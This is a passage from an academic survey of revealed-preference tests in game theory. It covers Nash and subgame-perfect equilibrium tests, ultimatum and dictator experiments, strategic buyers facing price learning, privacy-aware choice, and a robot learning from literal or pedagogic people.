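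Such preferences exist if and only if both conditions hold. The conditions extend familiar requirements on a single person's choices. Demuynck and Lauwers (2005) explain in *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries* that someone with a consistent ranking should not reconsider when options they did not choose disappear, and should choose from a combined menu what they chose from both of its parts. Crescenzi (2026) shows in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* that nearly the same two conditions, together with two mild requirements about dominant and dominated strategies, single out Nash equilibrium when the players' preferences are known.

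Adam and Eve from the Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate a violation. This time the observer sees them choose in five games but does not know their payoffs.

| Adam can choose | Eve can choose | Adam and Eve select |
|---|---|---|
| Dove or Hawk | only Dove | Hawk, Dove |
| Dove or Hawk | only Hawk | Hawk, Hawk |
| only Dove | Dove or Hawk | Dove, Hawk |
| only Hawk | Dove or Hawk | Hawk, Hawk |
| Dove or Hawk | Dove or Hawk | Dove, Dove |

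When both are free to choose, Adam and Eve play Dove. For this to be an equilibrium, Adam must like Dove at least as much as Hawk when Eve plays Dove. But when Dove is Eve's only action, Adam selects Hawk and not Dove, so he must strictly prefer Hawk. This violates persistence under contraction. The choices also violate persistence under expansion, because both players select Hawk in the second and fourth games but not in the fifth, which combines them. No preferences can make all five selections the equilibria of their games.

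Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve's action, and here the observer can see the answer. When Eve has only one action, Adam knows what she will do, so his choice shows directly which of his own actions he prefers. Indifference also no longer explains every observation, because if Adam and Eve did not care about the outcome, every joint action would be an equilibrium and the observer would expect them to select all of them.

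Adam and Eve could still be rational despite the violation. They may have agreed to play Dove whenever both are free to choose. Or Adam may want to repay Eve for choosing Dove when she could have chosen Hawk, and feel that he owes her nothing when she had no alternative. Sprumont's framework excludes this second explanation because it gives Adam a single ranking of joint actions that does not depend on what else Eve could have done. This kind of evidence also can't always distinguish selfish play from cooperation. Sprumont showed that, if two players select one joint action in each game, any behaviour that Nash equilibrium can explain can also be explained as cooperation, under suitably chosen preferences.

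With enough games, the observer can even test whether the players' interests are directly opposed. Suppose that two manufacturers sometimes both choose standard A and sometimes both choose standard B, but never choose different standards. Lee shows that they cannot be in a zero-sum game. Let V(A, B) be the first manufacturer's payoff when it chooses A and the other chooses B, and so on. If both-A and both-B are equilibria of a zero-sum game, then

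V(A, A) ≥ V(B, A) ≥ V(B, B) ≥ V(A, B) ≥ V(A, A).

The first and third steps hold because the first manufacturer has no reason to switch, and the second and fourth because the second manufacturer has none. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal, and the manufacturers should select mismatched standards as well. Lee proves that this requirement, that players can swap equilibrium actions freely, is the only one that zero-sum games add to Sprumont's two.

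### Incomplete records

Sprumont's theorem requires data on 49 games if each player has three actions, and on more than a million if each has ten. Real records contain only some of these games, which makes testing for Nash equilibrium harder. Galambos (2018), in *Descriptive Complexity and Revealed Preference Theory*, proved that deciding whether an arbitrary collection of observations fits Nash equilibrium is *NP-complete*, even with two players. No known method is guaranteed to solve such problems in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data, and such a method for one of them would yield one for all.

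The difficulty comes from the joint actions that the players did not select. If the players select exactly the equilibria, at least one player must want to deviate from each unselected joint action, but the observer may not know which player. Twenty such cases allow more than a million combinations of who wanted to deviate, each with different consequences for the players' rankings. Complete data avoid this problem because the games in which only one player has a choice show who would deviate.

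Galambos notes that the problem becomes much easier if the observer treats the players' observed choices as one equilibrium of possibly several. The observer can then list the comparisons each player's choices reveal and check whether any form a cycle, much as economists do for a single consumer. This approach also seems more sensible for most real data. If the manufacturers have always settled on A when both were free to choose, but each chooses B when the other is committed to B, then both choosing B is also an equilibrium, and the manufacturers fail Sprumont's test only because nobody has seen them play it.

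However, indifference can again explain everything. Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*, therefore require each player's action to be strictly optimal against what the others did. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) shows that finding suitable payoffs is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The observer can also add what they already know, for example that a firm earns more without a competitor. Under the strict requirement, the choices of the manufacturers who always settle on A can be explained, but those of Adam and Eve still cannot.

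## Opponents whose behaviour depends on the action chosen

A shopkeeper who is considering a price cut may expect her competitor to match it, but may expect no change if she leaves her prices alone. Her belief about the competitor then depends on which action she has in mind. To explain her choice, an observer has to replace the single probability p(s) with p(s given a), the probability she gives to the opponents' doing s if she does a. Her action a is optimal if, for every alternative b,

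Σ p(s given a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(s given b) · u(b, s), each summed over everything the opponents might do.

With a single belief, anything in the player's utility that depended only on the opponents' move cancelled out. Now it can matter. Suppose the firm in the entry game also owns a shop in the next town, which loses 2 if the rival enters the market, whether or not the firm enters too. If neither firm sees the other's decision, this loss changes nothing, and entry still implies that t, the value of entering alone, is at least 6q. But suppose the rival watches the firm first, and enters with probability q₁ if the firm is in the market and q₀ if it is not. The firm should then enter if

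t ≥ 8q₁ − 2q₀.

If the rival would enter only an empty market, q₁ is 0 and q₀ is 1, so t can be as low as −2. The firm may therefore enter a market at a loss to keep the rival out.

An observer who allows every belief of this kind can rule out very little. An action is optimal under some such beliefs whenever its best possible result is at least as good as the worst possible result of each alternative. In the store game, if the firm held the same belief about the rival whichever store it built, the shop could be optimal only if x, the superstore's payoff without a rival, was at most 14. But if the rival can see what the firm builds, the firm may have thought that a shop would keep the rival away and a superstore would provoke it to enter. The firm would then have expected 9 from the shop and 0 from the superstore, whatever x was. To learn anything about x, the observer needs evidence of how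 the rival responds to each kind of store.

### An offer that the other side can refuse

In the ultimatum game, the responder sees the offer before accepting or refusing it. Suppose a proposer has 10 dollars to divide and offers 4 rather than 1. Her utility is her own money plus w times the responder's money, and the observer wants to know w.

If the other player had to take whatever she gave, offering 4 would be worth 6 + 4w to her and offering 1 would be worth 9 + w. She would prefer to offer 4 only if w was at least 1, which means caring about a stranger's money at least as much as her own.

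Now let the responder refuse, leaving both with nothing. If the proposer thinks that an offer of 4 has a 0.95 chance of acceptance and an offer of 1 a 0.3 chance, she prefers to offer 4 when

0.95(6 + 4w) ≥ 0.3(9 + w),

that is, when w is at least about −0.86. A selfish proposer expects 5.70 dollars from the larger offer and 2.70 from the smaller one. Even a fairly spiteful proposer would offer 4. If the observer had used the same chance of acceptance for both offers, it would have cancelled, and the bound would have been 1 again. Treating the responder's behaviour as fixed therefore makes an ordinary selfish proposer look extraordinarily generous.

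The responder may have decided beforehand on the smallest amount she will accept, in which case her move depends on the offer but her plan does not. The proposer's two probabilities then amount to one belief about that minimum: a 30 per cent chance that it is 1 or less, 65 per cent that it is more than 1 but no more than 4, and 5 per cent that it is higher. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, describe the proposer's problem in a similar way. With M dollars to divide, the proposer chooses the offer X that maximises u(M − X)F(X), where F(X) is her probability that the responder will accept X.

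### Proposers and dictators

*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) tested whether fairness alone could explain the large offers people make in ultimatum games. It compared these offers with gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. If proposers cared only about fairness, they would give the same amounts in both games.

*Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the dictator sessions run by Forsythe and colleagues. Dictators and recipients sat in separate rooms, and each person played once with an anonymous partner. The experimenters ran a 5-dollar game in April and September, with and without real payment, and later a 10-dollar game with payment. In the 10-dollar game, 79 per cent of dictators gave something, 20 per cent gave half, and the most common gift was 3 dollars. When the money was real, Forsythe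 and colleagues found a significant difference between the dictator and ultimatum games, and doubling the amount did not change this.

Hoffman and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of dictators dividing 10 dollars gave 4 dollars or more. When they ran the ultimatum game with the same instructions, more than 85 per cent of proposers offered that much. If the two groups had similar preferences, at least 65 people in 100 would offer 4 dollars or more only when the recipient could refuse.

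Any estimate of w depends on the formula for utility, though the comparison does not. With the formula above, a dictator who gives x dollars has a utility of 10 + (w − 1)x, so she should give everything if w is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. The most common gift, 3 dollars, is optimal only if w is exactly 1. If her utility is instead the square root of her own money plus w times the square root of the recipient's, giving 3 dollars implies that w is about 0.65.

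A dictator may also expect a reaction from someone other than the recipient. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that dictators worried about the experimenter, who could see their choices and might think them greedy or not invite them back. They therefore gave each dictator an envelope of dollar bills and blank slips to open in private and remove ten items from, so nobody else could know who had given what. About two thirds gave nothing, and only 4 of 36 gave 3 dollars or more. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that giving depends mainly on expectations, and much less on a private taste for fairness.

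Bolton and colleagues found no such effect of being watched, and suggested that dictators give more in some studies than in others because the written instructions differ. So it remains unclear how much of a dictator's gift reflects concern for the recipient. The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers is more robust. When proposers had earned their role in a quiz and the instructions described the division as a sale, up to 45 per cent still offered 4 dollars or more in Hoffman and colleagues' ultimatum game, compared with 4 per cent in their dictator game.

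In another variant, the *impunity game*, a recipient who refuses an unequal split loses only their own share. Bolton and Zwick compared it with an ultimatum game with the same choice between an equal and an unequal split. In the last five rounds, the proposer chose the unequal split and the recipient accepted it in 30 per cent of the ultimatum games and in all of the impunity games. The possibility of refusal seems to influence proposers because it could cost them money, not merely because it would express disapproval.

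The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers may also be smaller in poorer countries. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, reports an overall mean of 41.5 per cent of the money across 96 average offers from ultimatum games and 25.3 per cent across 144 from dictator games. Its statistical model predicts offers of 38 and 21 per cent for the most economically developed country in the data, and 42 and 36 per cent for the least developed, where the difference between the games is not statistically significant. Experimenters in poorer countries more often worked outside a laboratory, but dictators still gave less in more developed countries after the analysis adjusted for this.

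### Testing everyone at once

If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. Many experimenters have treated larger offers as evidence against game theory. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls this premature, because such experiments show only that at least one of several assumptions about preferences, rationality and knowledge is false. A responder who would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer acts rationally when she refuses one dollar.

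*Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* (Ray and Zhou, 2000) shows how an observer can test the theory of *subgame perfect equilibrium* without assuming any preferences. It considers games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every player would choose optimally at every point in the game, including points that the play never reaches. In a finite game, one can find such an equilibrium by *backward induction*, starting with the last mover's best choice and working back to the first.

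The observer knows the game tree, which shows who moves when and what they can do, and sees what happens when some outcomes are removed. For example, suppose a firm can stay out of a market or enter it. If it enters, an established company can start a price war or share the market. The three possible records below are adapted from Ray and Zhou's examples.

| outcomes available | record 1 | record 2 | record 3 |
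|---|---|---|---|
| staying out, war or sharing | staying out | staying out | sharing |
| war or sharing | war | sharing | war |
| staying out or war | staying out | staying out | staying out |
| staying out or sharing | sharing | sharing | sharing |

When only two outcomes remain, one player's move decides between them, so the result reveals that player's preference. In every record, the firm prefers sharing to staying out and staying out to war. In record 1, the company prefers war to sharing, so the firm is right to stay out when all three outcomes are possible. No single decision-maker could have produced this record, because they would have to prefer war to sharing, sharing to staying out, and staying out to war.

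Ray and Zhou prove that a record fits subgame perfect equilibrium, with no ties in the players' rankings, if and only if it meets three conditions.

- *Acyclicity*: no player's choices between pairs of outcomes go round in a circle.
- *Internal consistency*: if the players pass through some point on the way to an outcome, they also reach that outcome when the game starts from that point.
- *Subgame consistency*: at each point, the player who moves prefers the outcome that follows to what would have followed from any other move.

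Record 2 violates subgame consistency because the firm stays out even though the company would share the market and the firm prefers sharing. Record 3 violates internal consistency because the company shares after the firm enters by choice but starts a war when the firm has to enter.

Record 2 could still be a Nash equilibrium if the firm believed an empty threat of war. *Observable implications of Nash and subgame-perfect behavior in extensive games* (Ray and Snyder, 2013) gives conditions that distinguish such play from subgame perfect play and from play that fits neither concept. The firm would also be right to stay out if the company punished only firms that could have stayed away, but the theory excludes this explanation, as Sprumont's framework did for Adam and Eve.

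A full test needs a lot of data, because a game with ten possible outcomes has more than a thousand reduced versions. Even a full test does not reveal every preference. In the example, the company never chooses between the firm staying out and any other outcome, so the observer cannot tell how much the company wants to keep the firm out.

### Testing only the first player

An observer explaining one player's action may not care whether the others are rational. *Revealed Preferences of Individual Players in Sequential Games* (Nishimura, 2021) provides a test for the first player to move that assumes nothing about whether later players are rational.

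In one of Nishimura's examples, a seller decides whether to enter a market. If the seller enters, a buyer chooses between the seller's product and a competitor's, and sometimes a third product is also available. The buyer never wants the third product when there is an alternative, but its presence makes the seller's product look better. The buyer therefore chooses the competitor's product when there are two products and the seller's when there are three. No ranking of the products can explain the buyer's choices, but the seller's behaviour is easy to explain. The seller enters only when the third product is available, because that is when the buyer will choose the seller's product.

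Nishimura tests how the first player's choice changes as the observer removes possibilities. If the player chooses an action from many, leading to some result, the player should make the same choice against each alternative action separately, as long as the later players keep the same options. When only two actions are available, the player should avoid a result only if every result the others would choose after the other action is better for the player. The observer learns which of two results is better from cases where only those two are possible and the player's first move decides between them. These direct choices must not contradict one another. Nishimura proves that a ranking of results explains the first player's behaviour if and only if all these conditions hold.

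Nishimura can apply the same test to the player who moves at any later point. If everyone passes, the observed play is subgame perfect.

The test requires the first player to predict the others correctly. Suppose the seller enters when only two products are available, expecting a sale, but the buyer chooses the competitor's product. If the seller stays out when the buyer could only choose the competitor's product, the seller fails the test, even though entering may have been a sensible response to a mistaken belief. Like Ray and Zhou's test, it also excludes later players who care what else the first player could have done. For example, a responder might refuse 2 dollars when the proposer could have offered 5, but accept 2 dollars when that was the most the proposer could offer.

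### What the observer learns without the game tree

Both tests rely on knowing who moved when. Bossert and Sprumont considered an observer who sees only which outcome results from each set of possible outcomes, and knows nothing about the players or the order of their moves. Nishimura reports their conclusion that such data cannot refute backward induction, because some game explains whatever the observer sees.

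Record 2, which no preferences could explain in the original game, shows how this can happen. Suppose the firm first decides which of two managers will take over. The first manager can choose war or sharing and prefers war. The second can choose sharing or staying out and prefers staying out. The firm ranks sharing first, staying out second and war last.

If all three outcomes are possible, the first manager would choose war and the second would stay out, so the firm appoints the second. If war is impossible, the first manager has to share, so the firm appoints the first. If staying out is impossible, the second manager has to share, so the firm appoints the second. If sharing is impossible, the firm again appoints the second manager, who stays out. These are the results in record 2. An observer who knows only the results of a negotiation and can imagine any order of moves will therefore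 always find an explanation.

### Foreseeing the next move or failing to

An observer cannot infer from the order of moves alone whether the first player foresaw the reaction. Echenique and Tserenjigmid study this question for a person who makes two choices and whose preferences change between them, so that the later self takes the place of an opponent. The observer sees the person's choices but not their plans. A *naive* person chooses the first step of the best available plan, without realising that the later self may abandon it. A *sophisticated* person predicts what the later self will do after each possible first step, and chooses the step with the best actual result.

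Two cafés illustrate the difference. Both always serve tea and juice, and each day one of them also serves cake.

| | cake is available at | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | café A | goes to B and has tea | goes to A and has tea |
| Tuesday | café B | goes to A and has tea | goes to B and has juice |

Ruth cannot be naive, because she would then have to prefer some drink at B to everything at A on Monday, and some drink at A to everything at B on Tuesday. But she may be sophisticated. If she knows that she will eat cake whenever she sees it, and would rather not, she should go to the café that has none.

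Paul can be naive. Each day he sets out for cake and changes his mind at the counter. But he cannot be sophisticated. He chooses tea at A even when cake is available, so he should expect to choose tea there without cake as well, and for the same reason he should expect to choose juice at B. On Monday he would have to prefer tea at A to juice at B, and on Tuesday the reverse. (Echenique and Tserenjigmid exclude ties, so he cannot be indifferent.)

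An observer who assumed the wrong kind of foresight would find no preferences that explain Ruth's behaviour or Paul's. With less data, the observer might infer the wrong preferences. An observer who saw only Ruth's Monday visit and assumed that she was naive would think she simply preferred café B. But if she was sophisticated, she may have avoided café A because she finds cake hard to resist.

### Cooperation between players who move at the same time

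When players choose simultaneously, neither can react to the other. A player may still think the other's choice is likely to resemble her own, for example because they have similar backgrounds. The following Prisoner's Dilemma lists the player's own payoffs first.

| | other cooperates | other defects |
|---|---|---|
| player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The player cooperates. Suppose again that her utility is her own payoff plus w times the other's. If she gave the other player's cooperation the same probability q whatever she did herself, cooperating was optimal when

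w ≥ (1 + q)/(4 − q).

This bound rises from 1/4 when q is 0 to 2/3 when q is 1. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers hers by 2 and raises the other's by 3. So the more she trusted the other player to cooperate, the more she must have cared about them. A selfish player would always defect, since defection is strictly dominant for her.

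Now let x be the probability that the other cooperates if she does, and y the probability that the other cooperates if she defects. The condition becomes

w ≥ (1 + 4y − 3x)/(4 − 2x + y).

| x | y | values of w that explain cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 or more |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 or more |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.23 or more |
| 1 | 0 | −1 or more |

With w = 0, her expected payoff is 3x from cooperating and 4y + 1 from defecting, so selfishness explains cooperation if 3x is at least 4y + 1. This requires x to exceed y by at least 1/3. If she is certain that the other player will do whatever she does, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

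### Causal and evidential reasoning

Decision theorists disagree about whether such beliefs can justify cooperating. According to *causal decision theory*, a player should judge an action by what it would bring about. Her choice cannot affect the other player's simultaneous choice, so she should use the same probability that the other player cooperates for both of her actions, and a selfish player should defect whatever x and y are. According to *evidential decision theory*, she should use the probabilities she would have if she learned that she had chosen the action. If her cooperation is good evidence that the other player will cooperate, that is a reason to cooperate. The two theories agree about the ultimatum game, because the offer causes the responder's reaction.

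Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, defend beliefs that depend on the player's own action. Drawing on Richard Jeffrey, they argue that a player can maximise expected utility without treating the other's choice as independent of her own. Treating it as independent requires a further assumption, *ratifiability*. An action is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility under the probabilities the player would have after choosing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player who cooperates and believes the other will cooperate with probability x has an expected payoff of 3x. Under that same belief, defecting would give her an expected payoff of 4x + 1, so cooperation is never ratifiable for her.

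Larrouy and Lecouteux explain the dependence with *simulation theory*, the psychological theory that people predict others by imagining themselves in the others' position. A player who does this may take her own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

Binmore calls this kind of argument the "fallacy of the twins". Larrouy and Lecouteux quote him as saying that two rational players reason alike because "the rational thing to think is the same in both cases". Neither player could change the other's reasoning by changing her own. A defender of evidential reasoning can point out that two people who reason evidentially get 3 each, while two selfish causal reasoners get 1 each. A causal reasoner can reply that each cooperator could have got 5 by defecting, and that the cooperators did well because of whom they played against.

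Binmore's argument seems convincing as advice to a player who is sure that her choice has no influence, but an observer is explaining what a player did, and people can act on reasoning that the observer considers mistaken. Larrouy and Lecouteux cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which people cooperated more often when they did not know the other player's choice than when they knew that the other had cooperated. Selfish players who treat their own choice as evidence of the other's could behave this way, because they have nothing left to infer once they know what the other chose.

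That comparison alone does not rule out altruism. Someone with w = 0.5 would defect against a known cooperator, because cooperating in that case requires w to be at least 2/3, but would cooperate under uncertainty if q was no more than 2/3. But she would also cooperate with a known defector, which Shafir and Tversky found people rarely did. Their results are therefore evidence against this simple form of altruism, although people who do not think through each possibility separately might behave the same way without having any belief about correlation.

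Allowing these beliefs also makes cooperation easy to explain in many other games. Larrouy and Lecouteux prove that players can justify any combination of actions that is better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium. They require each player's belief to make sense from the other's point of view. For example, two players cannot both expect to match each other's choices while sometimes ending up in mutual defection, because each would then do better by always cooperating. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection both remain possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

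Even an observer who knows x and y therefore has to decide how the player used them. Suppose a player cooperated and reports that x was 0.8 and y was 0.2. If she reasoned evidentially, w is at least −0.23, so she may have been selfish or even slightly spiteful. If she reasoned causally, she used a single probability q between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on how likely she thought she was to cooperate. The lower bound on w is then between 0.32 and 0.56, so she must have cared about the other player.

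## When the observer is also a player

So far the players have had no reason to care what the observer concluded about them. But if a shop sets each customer's price based on their past purchases, a customer pays more if the shop concludes that they are willing to. Customers may choose with this in mind, and the shop has to allow for that when it explains their choices.

### A refused price

A seller offers a buyer a fish for 10 dollars and will offer her another next week. Each fish is worth v dollars to her, and only she knows v. She refuses the first offer, so the seller concludes that v is low and lowers next week's price to 5 dollars. If she had bought the fish, the price would have stayed at 10.

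A *naive* buyer, who ignores the seller's inference, refuses only if v is at most 10. A forward-looking buyer with a higher v gives up a gain of v − 10 this week by refusing but saves 5 next week, so she refuses at any value up to 15. If she counts a dollar next week as only δ dollars now, the limit is 10 + 5δ, so the seller also needs to know how patient she is.

The buyer's calculation would be the same if the seller halved the price of anything unsold without inferring anything about her. But a seller who does draw inferences from her choice should draw different ones if she expects this. Suppose the seller initially thinks that v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. If it infers from a refusal that v is below 10, its best price next week is 5 after a refusal and 10 after a purchase, as in the example. If it expects the buyer to foresee those prices, it infers from a refusal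 that v is below 15, and its best prices are 7.50 and 15 respectively. Its expected revenue over the two weeks is as follows.

| | naive buyer | buyer who foresees prices of 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| seller assumes she is naive | 11.25 | 7.50 |
| seller assumes she foresees those prices | 9.69 | 9.06 |

With either buyer, the wrong assumption costs the seller about 1.56.

If the buyer reasons further and foresees prices of 7.50 and 15, she refuses at any value up to 17.50. A seller who expects this will change its prices again, and the limit rises to 18.75 and eventually to 20. At that point every buyer refuses to pay 10, so the seller learns nothing from a refusal.

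A seller who understands this would start with a lower price. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) analyzes the case where the seller also chooses the first price. On the scale of our example, the seller expects to earn 11.43 if all buyers are naive and 9 if they are all forward-looking. It could earn 10 from either group by promising to charge 10 in both weeks, if buyers believed the promise. Being able to use what it learns therefore leaves the seller worse off when buyers are forward-looking. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* describes this problem as a form of the "ratchet effect", which also leads firms to hold back when a regulator will raise their targets if they do well.

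Patel and colleagues find that adding some naive buyers to a forward-looking population reduces the seller's revenue further, to about 8.7 when 37 per cent are naive. Forward-looking buyers can then pass for naive ones with low values, so they refuse more often. The seller has to infer a buyer's value and her foresight together. If half of all buyers are naive and the other half refuse at any value up to 15, three in five refusals come from forward-looking buyers, and one in five comes from someone who values the fish at more than 10.

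The seller's problem can be worse over a longer period. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) consider a buyer who wants a fresh fish every day. They cite results by Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole and by Klaus Schmidt, which imply that a seller who cannot commit to future prices will charge the lowest value any buyer might have on all but the last few days. If the seller can promise not to raise the price after a purchase, its revenue can grow roughly with the square root of the number of days. But for sales with no final day, Patel and colleagues find equilibria in which the seller learns a useful amount and earns a substantial share of what it could earn with full commitment, even if naive buyers are rare.

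### Forward induction

The seller wanted to learn the buyer's preferences. In other games, the observer already knows the other player's preferences and wants to predict that player's next move. *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) discusses a game in which Bob can take a sure payoff of 2 or give it up to play a coordination game with Ann. If he enters, Ann sees this, and they then choose simultaneously.

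| | Bob goes Left | Bob goes Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes Up | Ann 3, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Ann goes Down | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 3 |

Suppose Bob enters. If he planned to go Left, he could get at most 1, less than the 2 he gave up. Ann concludes that he plans to go Right and that he thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance she will go Down, since otherwise he would expect less than 2. She therefore goes Down. If Bob foresees this, he enters and gets 3. Ann's reasoning is an example of *forward induction*, in which a player looks for a sensible explanation of an earlier move and uses it to predict what comes next.

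Ann's inference depends on knowing Bob's payoffs. If the sure payoff were worth only 0.5 to him, he might have entered planning to go Left, expecting her to go Up. She should go Down only if she thinks the chance that he goes Right is at least three in four, so even moderate doubt about his payoffs could change her choice.

The inference also requires Bob to best respond to a belief about Ann. If he chose by tossing a coin at each step, he would be as likely to go Left as Right, so Ann's expected payoff would be 1.5 from Up and 0.5 from Down. If he instead followed maxmax, another non-strategic rule, he would enter and go Right because 3 is his highest possible payoff. Ann would then predict his move correctly but would be wrong to think that he expected her to go Down.

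Battigalli and Friedenberg point out that Ann must also consider which beliefs Bob could have held in the context. They imagine a society with a "lady's choice convention", in which everyone expects a woman in Ann's position to go for her best payoff, and everyone knows that everyone expects this. Bob is then sure that Ann would go Up, so if he is rational he takes the 2. If he enters anyway, Ann knows that he didn't expect her to go Down, so she has to conclude that he is irrational. She may then expect him to go Left, in which case her best response is to go Up, as the convention predicts.

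With or without the convention, Ann treats Bob as rational for as long as his behaviour allows. Battigalli and Friedenberg call this *strong belief* in his rationality. The convention leaves fewer beliefs that could explain Bob's entry, so he can rationally stay out, which the standard argument rules out.

This matters to an outsider who sees Bob take the sure payoff and wants to know w, its value to Bob. Suppose Ann knows w.

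| how the outsider thinks Bob expected Ann to respond to entry | values of w that explain staying out |
|---|---|
| in any way at all | 0.75 or more |
| by forward induction | 0.75 to 1, or 3 or more |
| by going Up, as the convention requires | 1 or more |

The lowest bound is 0.75 because, whatever Bob believes about Ann, either Left or Right gives him an expected payoff of at least that much. Under forward induction, the explaining set has a gap where w is between 1 and 3, because Ann would take entry as a sign that Bob was going Right, so he should have entered. If w is below 1, he might have entered to go Left, so he can't be sure how she would respond.

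### Choosers who care what their choices reveal

The buyer cared about what the seller inferred only because it affected the price. Other people may dislike being known even when it has no other consequences. In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) ask what an observer can learn about such a person.

Suppose a reader prefers political blog a to b and b to c, but knows that an observer is monitoring her choices. She thinks the observer will conclude that she prefers whatever she picks to everything else on the menu, so she cares about both the blog she reads and what her choice reveals. Cummings and colleagues assume that she always prefers to reveal less about herself and that her ranking of the blogs does not depend on what she reveals.

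These seemingly restrictive assumptions still allow the reader to choose c. Choosing a would reveal that she prefers it to b and c, while choosing c would appear to reveal that she prefers it to a and b. Both choices reveal two comparisons, so a general wish to reveal less does not favour either one. The observer can always suppose that her dislike of revealing her taste for a outweighed the enjoyment she would have got from reading it.

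Cummings and colleagues prove that these suppositions never conflict, however many menus the observer sees. Any record with one choice from each menu is compatible with any strict ranking of the objects. The observer gains nothing by designing the menus or by knowing that the reader cares about privacy. The result also holds if the reader expects the observer to know this, expects the observer to know that she expects it, and so on. The reader's preferences are strict, so indifference can't explain her choices as it could earlier, but the observer still can't discover how she ranks the blogs.

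To learn more, an observer has to make assumptions about the cost to the reader of each revelation. Cummings and colleagues suggest subtracting a separate cost for each revealed comparison from the utility of the blog itself. Some choices would contradict this model. Suppose the reader picks b when she can choose between a and b, but picks a when c is also available. The cost of revealing that she prefers b to c must then be higher than the cost of revealing that she prefers a to c. With a fourth blog, d, similar reversals could imply that "a over c" has a higher cost than "d over c", and that "d over c" has a higher cost than "b over c". No set of costs could satisfy all three conditions.

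Even with separate costs, an observer who sees only choices between two blogs can reconcile those choices with any ranking of the blogs. But if no revelation costs the reader more than k, her choice of b over a shows that a is worth at most k more to her than b. The seller had a limit of this kind, because the buyer could save only 5 dollars by hiding her value.

### Choosers who want to be understood

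Some people adapt their behaviour to help the observer. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, analysed data from 657 people they had asked to use a music player that was supposedly learning their tastes. Participants liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs if told that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes, but only 6.4 if told that it mainly tracked listening time. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the difference came from what participants believed about the observer. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some of them ignored things they liked, so as not to get too many similar recommendations. A platform therefore can't assume that someone who skips a song disliked it.

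*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies a robot that tries to learn what a person wants, where both benefit if the robot succeeds. A *literal* person does what is best for the task, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will teach the robot the goal. The robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

In their example, the robot knows that it may use the pavement and must work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, whereas a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot started with even odds that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the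 person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero. If that person was in fact literal, the pedagogic robot has ruled out grass without enough evidence, while a literal robot watching a pedagogic person still gives grass a one-third chance when it should have ruled it out.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst, although ties are possible.

1. a pedagogic person with a pedagogic robot
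2. a pedagogic person with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a pedagogic robot

The proof compares four pairs of person and robot, each with the next. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot best responds to a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person would. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot best responds to a literal person. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one therefore does no better, and may do worse, than a robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one.

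This supports the view that literal interpretation is safer when the observer doesn't know which kind of person it faces. But the proof requires shared interests, because its second step assumes that whatever helps the person also helps the robot. The fish seller can't assume this about a buyer, and its lowest revenue, 7.50, came from treating a forward-looking buyer as naive. The ranking also compares results from two different people, so it doesn't show which mistake does more harm with the same person.

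Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved across a grid to a goal, knowing which colours of tile were safe and which would lose them points. Some played only for their own points. Others also earned points for a learner who would watch them and then play on a different grid. As the ranking predicts, a robot inferred the safe colours less accurately when it mistook literal players for teachers than when it mistook teachers for literal players. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, a robot that assumed they were teaching did slightly worse than one that assumed they were playing literally, although the difference was not statistically significant.

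One reason may be that people who are trying to teach don't always behave as the pedagogic model predicts. It described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent but still beat the literal robot's, so the mixture explains only part of the result. They also show that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring goals. If only people with one goal take some action, an observer can infer the goal from it even if the model is wrong about how common the action is. Errors matter more for actions that people with different goals might take.

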